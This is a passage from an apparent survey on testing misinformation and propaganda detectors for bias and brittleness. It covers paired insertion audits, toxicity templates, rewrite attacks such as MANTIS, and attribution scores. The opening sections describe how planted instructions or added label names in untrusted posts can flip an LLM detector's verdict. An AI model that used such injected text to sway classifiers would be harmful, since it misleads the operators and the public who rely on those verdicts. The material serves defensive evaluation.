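*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why planted instructions may fail. Fact-checking agents split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. A passage of instructions has little in common with the evidence they are looking for, so they seldom retrieve it. The paper adds that paraphrasing the retrieved text is a simple defence, since the paraphrase may not preserve an instruction. Neither the search nor the paraphrasing of retrieved text protects a detector from an instruction inside the post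 it is judging, because the detector receives the post without a search.

Changes that contain no command can also mislead these systems. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used persuasion techniques to alter claims from two Wikipedia-based collections, which caused errors in both RoBERTa and prompted language models. The paper identifies manipulative wording as the main concern for future defences. Liu and colleagues report that typing errors, tautologies and phonetic misspellings are especially disruptive to both language models and older fact-checkers. A tautology is true whatever the facts are, so adding one should never change a verdict. If it does, the model has a weakness besides its tendency to follow instructions.

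### From ticket sorting to judging news

The same basic attack applies to any misinformation or propaganda detector whose input contains both the label names and untrusted text. Studies have demonstrated it on open and commercial models, in tasks including news topic classification and spam filtering, and planted instructions changed real fact-checking verdicts in Wu and colleagues' tests. An operator who prompts a language model to judge posts should assume that added text about the verdict can affect it. The size of the effect is much less certain. It varied about tenfold between models in a single study, and no result here shows how often adding a label name to a news article flips a model's judgment of its propaganda or credibility.

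The effect could plausibly be larger or smaller. Label names such as "true", "false", "rumour" and "propaganda" are ordinary words in news, so a model trained on many honest articles that contain them may treat them as weak evidence that an article is itself misinformation or propaganda. Or it may, like the released version of Laya, rate an article about Russian propaganda as propaganda because the word appears in it. In that case, articles about misinformation would cause errors even without an attack.

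The effect of claims of authority is just as uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models caught fake articles with invented authorities more often than fake articles with added true statements. But those authorities vouched for the story, while the claims in the Laya and AG News studies were about the label, and a model might handle the two differently.

Some detectors receive label names for legitimate reasons. Mazzoni and Failla gave their models earlier posts and the decisions made on them as precedents. Jev generally made better decisions with precedents. Laya often changed how many posts it flagged without becoming better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. The label names in the precedents could have caused this by influencing Laya directly, but so could the other people's posts that the precedents included. Replacing the decisions with arbitrary codes would help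 separate the two effects. Mazzoni and Failla did this for one collection, Facebook's hate-speech rules, but as a check on precedents, not as a test of label names.

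## Telling bias from brittleness when a verdict changes

Suppose a detector flags the false Harrowmere item but passes it once someone adds the county's name. The detector may be biased, meaning that a particular word, topic or group systematically shifts its verdicts in one direction. Or it may be brittle, so that many kinds of small edits change its verdicts in no fixed direction. Rebalancing the training articles that mention the county could remove a bias, but a brittle detector would still change its verdict when someone added a different word.

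### Four explanations and what they predict

When an inserted word changes a verdict, the detector may have learned to associate that word with a label. The original text may also have been so close to the decision threshold that almost any edit would have changed the verdict. The detector may match the word to a label name or follow it as a command. Or the word may have changed what the text says, so the new verdict could be correct. These explanations predict different results when a tester varies the insertion.

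| Explanation | Control word in the same place | Negated mention of the word | Same word in texts of the other class | Items far from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Few flips | Most of the shift remains | Same direction, so few flips | Similar shift in log-odds, few flips |
| Instability near the threshold | About as many flips | About as many flips | Flips there too | Small shifts either way, no flips |
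| Matching a label name or command | Few flips | Shift remains if the model ignores negation | Always towards the named label | Flips possible if the shift is large |
| Real change in meaning | Few flips | Effect disappears or reverses | Depends on what the word does to each text | Flips even for confident verdicts |

The predictions follow from a simple model of the score:

log-odds after = log-odds before + effect of adding any word + effect of this word

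A control insertion estimates the middle term. If the item was merely unstable, the last term is close to zero and the control flips about as many verdicts as the word under test. If the detector has learned an association, the last term is large and has the same sign in most texts. The county's name then lowers the log-odds of "non-credible" for both false and honest items. This gets some false items past the detector but moves honest items further from the threshold, so nearly all the new errors are false items judged credible.

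An unstable detector can also make most of its new errors in one class if the false items happen to be closer to the threshold than the honest ones, so changes in score are a better guide than changes in verdict. In a word-count detector, adding the county's name lowers the log-odds by about the same amount whether an item is borderline or so far from the threshold that its verdict stays the same.

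Testing negated labels helps identify a detector that reacts to label names. In Khan and P's controls, the released Laya model chose the attacker's label more often after a sentence denying that label than after the bare label name. But their fine-tuned version handled negation much better and still responded to label names, so passing this test doesn't rule out label matching.

Renaming the labels is a more direct test. If the operator replaces "credible" with an arbitrary code, the word "credible" in an article should lose most of its effect, but a learned association with the county's name should remain. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, a system called VON returned identical probabilities under every set of label names because its input never contains them. Changing only how the options appear in the input removed the effect of label names from one typed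 decision model and added it to another.

To find out whether an edit changed the meaning, the tester has to ask people to label both versions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which an edit should make no difference, from sensitivity tests, in which a minimal edit changes the correct label. A detector needs to pass both kinds. One that labels every text "credible" passes every invariance test, including the one with the county's name, but its verdict also stays the same when someone inserts "not" into a true claim.

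### An audit of 500 articles

Suppose a tester takes 500 articles that a detector classifies correctly and makes two copies of each. The tester inserts a topical word into one copy and a neutral word of similar length and frequency at the same position in the other. Human reviewers confirm that neither word changes the correct label. The topical word flips 60 verdicts and the neutral word flips 15, and 8 articles are counted in both totals.

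| | Neutral word flips the verdict | Neutral word does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical word flips the verdict | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Topical word does not | 7 | 433 | 440 |
| Total | 15 | 485 | 500 |

The flip rates are 12% and 3%, so the paired difference is 9 percentage points. The 8 articles that flipped both times cancel out, which leaves 52 that only the topical word flipped and 7 that only the neutral word flipped:

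difference = (52 − 7) / 500 = 0.09

standard error = √[52 + 7 − (52 − 7)² / 500] / 500 = 0.0148

The 95% interval is 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.0148, or about 6 to 12 percentage points. Instability can't explain most of the flips, because it would have affected the neutral copies too.

The overlap also shows some instability. If the two words flipped articles independently, only about 60 × 15 / 500 = 1.8 articles would have flipped both times. Instead, 8 did, so some articles were probably close to the threshold and would have flipped after many different insertions.

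Either a learned association or a reaction to a label name could still explain this result. If the topical word isn't a label name or part of a command, a learned association is more likely, and the tester can check whether the log-odds moved in the same direction in both classes. The 9-point figure applies only to articles like those in the sample, because a sample with more borderline articles would give a higher flip rate for the same shift in score.

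The difference also depends on the neutral word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for words associated with particular labels in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The words "for" and "to" were most strongly associated with the label "neutral", and "there" with "entailment". So even a function word can be a poor control. A tester with access to the training data should check how often each candidate word occurs with each label.

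### Testing many words

A statistically significant difference is fairly good evidence if the tester tried only one word, but not if the tester tried 200 and reported the best of them. At the usual 5% level, a word with no special effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant, so testing 200 such words would produce about 10 false findings.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 200 words, each word's p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The topical word's p-value in the audit is far below this threshold. If the topical word had no more effect than the neutral word, the 59 articles that only one of the words flipped should split about evenly. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 52 to 7 would then be about 1.4 in a billion.

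Gardner and colleagues applied the correction to 28,000 words in SNLI. They were testing the data rather than a model, and calculated for each word

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

where p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected without any association. After correction at the 1% level, a word needs a z of about 5. In the earlier example, the county's name appeared in 360 articles, of which 300 were credible, so its z is (0.833 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 360) = 12.6.

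*CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a data set of commonsense statements, applied the same test to 3,852 words and flagged 83. Without the correction, about 39 words would be expected to reach significance at the 1% level by chance.

A word can fail this test and still affect a detector. Donald Trump's name occurred in 29 of Zhu and colleagues' earlier Weibo items, one of which was fake. Since a quarter of all items were fake, the name's z is only −2.7, which a corrected test would treat as possibly due to chance. But naive Bayes learns chance associations along with lasting ones, so a detector trained on those items would still give the name a weight of −2.2, which an insertion test would measure directly.

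The correction is also strict enough to miss some real effects. A tester with enough articles can screen all the words on one half of them, then test only the ten words with the largest differences on the other half, so that the correction covers ten tests instead of thousands. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the size of each effect, because the words that rank highest in the screening usually do so partly by chance.

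### Matched templates in toxicity research

Researchers studying toxic comments faced the same problem several years earlier. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The network was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

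"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" tests a toxicity classifier on sentence templates with a blank, filled with each of 51 identity terms. This produces 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Within a template, only the term changes, and the correct label stays the same. If the classifier flags a harmless template with one term but passes it with the others, the term must be responsible.

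To measure the variation, they added up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They then retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to provide harmless uses of the most skewed terms. A control model got the same number of randomly chosen passages. They trained each model ten times.

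| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gaps between terms, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed gaps between terms, missed toxic comments | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The targeted passages reduced the variation in false positives by 29%, and the random ones did not reduce it, so having more data does not by itself explain the improvement. The reported sums exceed 51, the maximum for a single model tested on 51 terms, so they probably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is still large.

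*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) used similar templates on two versions of a toxicity model and found that the later one had less of this bias but still had some. Names can have the same effect. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a sentence expressing hatred of a singer scored 0.90 for toxicity with Justin Timberlake's name and 0.69 with Rihanna's. At a threshold of 0.75, a moderation system would flag only the Timberlake version.

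Templates replace one term with another, so they compare terms but don't show the effect of adding one. They also work only where the term can't affect the correct label. A tester could use them on a propaganda detector by writing the same loaded sentence about 20 different towns. This would fail with a fact-checker, because a claim that the water is unsafe may be true of one town and false of another. Template sentences are also short and artificial, which makes the labels clear but leaves out most of what a detector would find in a news article.

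### Several rewrites of the same article

*MANTIS* (2026) uses a language model to change how whole articles present their claims. The model rewrites each article's writing style (newsroom or tabloid), emotional expression (neutral or intense) and dissemination framing (public information or a bid for attention), with instructions not to change the factual claims. In the tests, fake articles get the more respectable option for each and real articles get the more sensational one. These are rewrites, not keyword insertions, but they help to separate bias from brittleness because each article goes through several different changes.

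The main measure is the union attack success rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after at least one of the three rewrites. The test sets contain 1,584 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 90 political ones from PolitiFact, with equal numbers of real and fake articles.

| Detector | Accuracy on originals, GossipCop | Union rate, GossipCop | Accuracy on originals, PolitiFact | Union rate, PolitiFact |
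|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 74.3% | 15.7% | 89.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 55.9% | 34.9% | 72.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 54.4% | 10.3% | 66.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 60.2% | 9.6% | 81.1% | 24.7% |
| AdSent, trained to resist changes of sentiment | 79.4% | 12.9% | 90.0% | 8.6% |
| MANTIS | 78.6% | 5.1% | 93.7% | 7.5% |

A low union rate doesn't always mean a detector is robust. Qwen2.5 was right about only 54.4% of the GossipCop stories, little better than the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer.

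Testing with only one kind of rewrite would have missed many failures. On GossipCop, Llama initially classified about 885 articles correctly, then failed on about 309 of them after at least one rewrite. More than half of those 309 failed after only one kind of rewrite: 41 after the style rewrite, 42 after the emotional one and 82 after the dissemination one.

The results show signs of both bias and brittleness. Every rewrite makes fake articles look more credible and real ones less so, so a detector biased by presentation should lose accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy on GossipCop hardly changed, at 73.2%, 73.3% and 75.1% after the three rewrites. Yet its verdicts on about 12% of all the articles changed from right to wrong after at least one rewrite. Changes from wrong to right must have offset most of these errors, and a bias towards respectable presentation can't explain those corrections. RoBERTa's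 behaviour on GossipCop therefore looks mainly like brittleness.

On 1,350 Chinese items from the Weibo21 data set, by contrast, Llama's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 36.0% after the dissemination rewrite, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random instability would tend to lower accuracy only towards 50%. Llama's verdicts instead followed the presentation more often than the truth, which is a bias.

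*MANTIS* doesn't distinguish bias from brittleness. It has no neutral paraphrase as a control, so some of the errors could come from rewriting in general. A second comparison would be to make fake articles more sensational and real ones more sober. A biased detector should then improve, while a brittle one would still make new errors.

The training method behind the best results makes all six versions of each training article in advance. At each step it selects the version with the highest loss, meaning the one for which the detector gives the correct label the lowest probability, and trains on it together with the original:

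total loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst version

For GossipCop, λ was 0.714. The union rate was 5.06% with the worst version, 8.95% with a randomly selected version, and 9.13% with training on originals alone. Most of the improvement over prompted Llama therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning. On PolitiFact, the difference between MANTIS and AdSent is about one article.

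Two annotators compared 60 pairs of originals and rewrites, and judged that 58 preserved the claims. If about 3% of all rewrites change a claim, then roughly 10% of articles with three rewrites would have at least one that does. Some of the remaining 5% of failures may therefore be reasonable responses to a changed claim.

### When a topic counts as evidence

A detector isn't necessarily making a mistake when a topical word shifts its score. If 83% of the articles that name the county are credible, a detector with no other information about such an article should rate it as more likely to be credible. Doctors similarly use a patient's age to judge how likely a disease is, although age is not a symptom.

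Gardner and colleagues take the opposite view for tasks that require understanding language. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label, because its contribution depends on the rest of the text. "Amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. They accept that using the word improves accuracy on ordinary reviews, but object that the resulting score is weak evidence of whether the model understands them.

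Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that nearly every word will be correlated with some label, so correlation alone can't identify the harmful cases. In his example, a restaurant review, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a favourable opinion. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The association with "pizza" is less reliable because it fails on reviews by people who dislike pizza. Telling the two kinds of word apart requires knowledge of the task.

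*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on. The county's name is irrelevant for a detector that judges credibility. The word "not" partly determines whether a claim is true, so training a fact-checker to ignore it would damage the fact-checker.

The statistical argument for using the county's name also assumes that authors choose their words without regard to the detector. In the earlier example, 30% of credible articles contained the name. The assumption would fail if some authors of non-credible articles that lack the name started adding it to influence the detector.

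| Share of these authors who add the name | Non-credible articles containing it | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | −1.61 |
| 10% | 15.4% | −0.67 |
| 25.5% | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 53% | +0.57 |

Once about a quarter of them add the name, it carries no information. If more do, it becomes evidence against an article, as dictionary words did for Lowd and Meek's spam filters. But the detector keeps using −1.61 until someone retrains it.

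Words that raise suspicion also become less informative, because authors can leave them out. The name of the water-treatment chemical appeared in 20% of propaganda articles and 5% of reliable ones. If three quarters of the propagandists who had used the name avoided it, both shares would be 5% and the correct weight would be zero. Honest outlets with no reason to hide their subject would keep using the name, and the old detector would still treat their articles as suspicious.

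Collecting more articles in the same way wouldn't reduce the skew and would only make it look more certain. Gardner and colleagues model this kind of skew by assuming that the collector rejects a share r of the examples that combine a word with one particular label. The word then appears with the other label in 1 / (2 − r) of cases, however large the collection becomes. An r of 0.8 gives 83%, the figure for the county's name.

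Topical evidence is therefore easiest to defend when authors have little reason to respond to the detector, for example when a researcher estimates how much misinformation an old archive contains. It is much harder to defend in a filter that blocks posts automatically, because authors can see which posts get through.

### False alarms on honest reporting

Even with no attacker, a detector that gives weight to a topic can gain average accuracy while harming people who report honestly on that topic. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 honest articles, of which 200 are about water safety. It wrongly flags 30% of those 200 and 1% of the other 9,800. The overall false alarm rate is only 1.6% (158 of 10,000), but the Harrowmere council and every local reporter covering its water face a rate of 30%.

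Measuring accuracy separately for each topic can also hide the problem. Dixon and colleagues constructed an example with comments that mention tall, average and short people. Within each group, the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.93. But it scored all the comments about short people higher, so many harmless ones ranked above toxic comments about the other groups, and the AUC for all comments together was 0.79. A news detector could likewise rank articles about water very well against one another but score them all too high for the threshold shared by all topics. The operator therefore needs each topic's false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

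Jose and colleagues' error analysis suggests which kinds of honest reporting propaganda detectors might wrongly flag. Their classifier for appeals to fear had trouble distinguishing fear-mongering from factual reports about earthquakes. Their name-calling classifier could flag an article for quoting someone else's insult. Reporters who cover disasters or political quarrels can hardly avoid such material. The analysis gives examples but not false alarm rates by topic.

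*MANTIS* compares nine topics on Weibo21, with 75 real and 75 fake items for each. Averaged over four prompted models, accuracy differed significantly between topics. Military news was generally easier to classify, and education and disasters were harder. There was no significant evidence that the rewrites affected some topics more than others. However, accuracy combines missed fakes with false alarms, and 75 real items per topic give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 8 of them, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 5% to 20%.

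An insertion test, which adds the chemical's name to articles about other subjects, isolates the effect of that word. A topic comparison also reflects the effects of the related words, typical sources and style found in honest articles about water, which may raise the score further. A detector could pass the insertion test for each word individually and still flag too many of these articles.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the scores are used. Dixon and colleagues distinguish a model's bias from the unfairness of its use. If a platform removes everything above a threshold, it will also remove honest reporting on the topic when the scores are too high. If moderators review every post before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same bias speeds up publication of posts about that topic and delays other posts.

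### What attribution scores can add

An attribution score estimates how much each word or other feature contributed to one verdict. In a word-count model, this is the word's weight multiplied by its count. For neural networks, developers use approximations such as SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the input features.

Faye and colleagues used SHAP to compare how much each group of features contributed to their propaganda detector's predictions. With a random split of the articles, the vocabulary summary contributed most. Persuasion techniques contributed most when the test articles came from less credible mainstream outlets. The researchers caution that the explanations are local, meaning they apply to individual articles and depend on the data set.

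Mean absolute contributions can't distinguish bias from brittleness, because they ignore the sign of each contribution. A word that lowers the log-odds by 1 in every article has a mean absolute contribution of 1, and so does a word that raises them by 1 in half the articles and lowers them by 1 in the rest. Their signed means are −1 and 0, respectively. A tester should report the signed mean, which can reveal a consistent direction, and how widely the contributions vary.

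*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) calculated the mean attribution of each identity term in a toxicity classifier, using templates developed by Dixon and colleagues. Because the templates hold the rest of the sentence constant, they make it easier to see whether a term contributes more than it should. The same calculation on ordinary news would mix the effect of a place name with the effects of the stories it appears in.

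A large attribution doesn't establish that the detector made a mistake. "Not" should contribute heavily to a fact-checker's verdict, and attribution methods don't measure whether a word's contribution is justified. An attribution for a word already in an article also doesn't give the effect of adding that word to a different article, because an encoder's output depends on the surrounding text. Liang and colleagues' Boston roads example shows how misleading this extrapolation can be, since three edits together did far more than their separate effects suggested. Attribution scores are most useful for choosing which words to test. A developer can use them to pick 20 suspicious words from a vocabulary of thousands, then run the paired audit on those.
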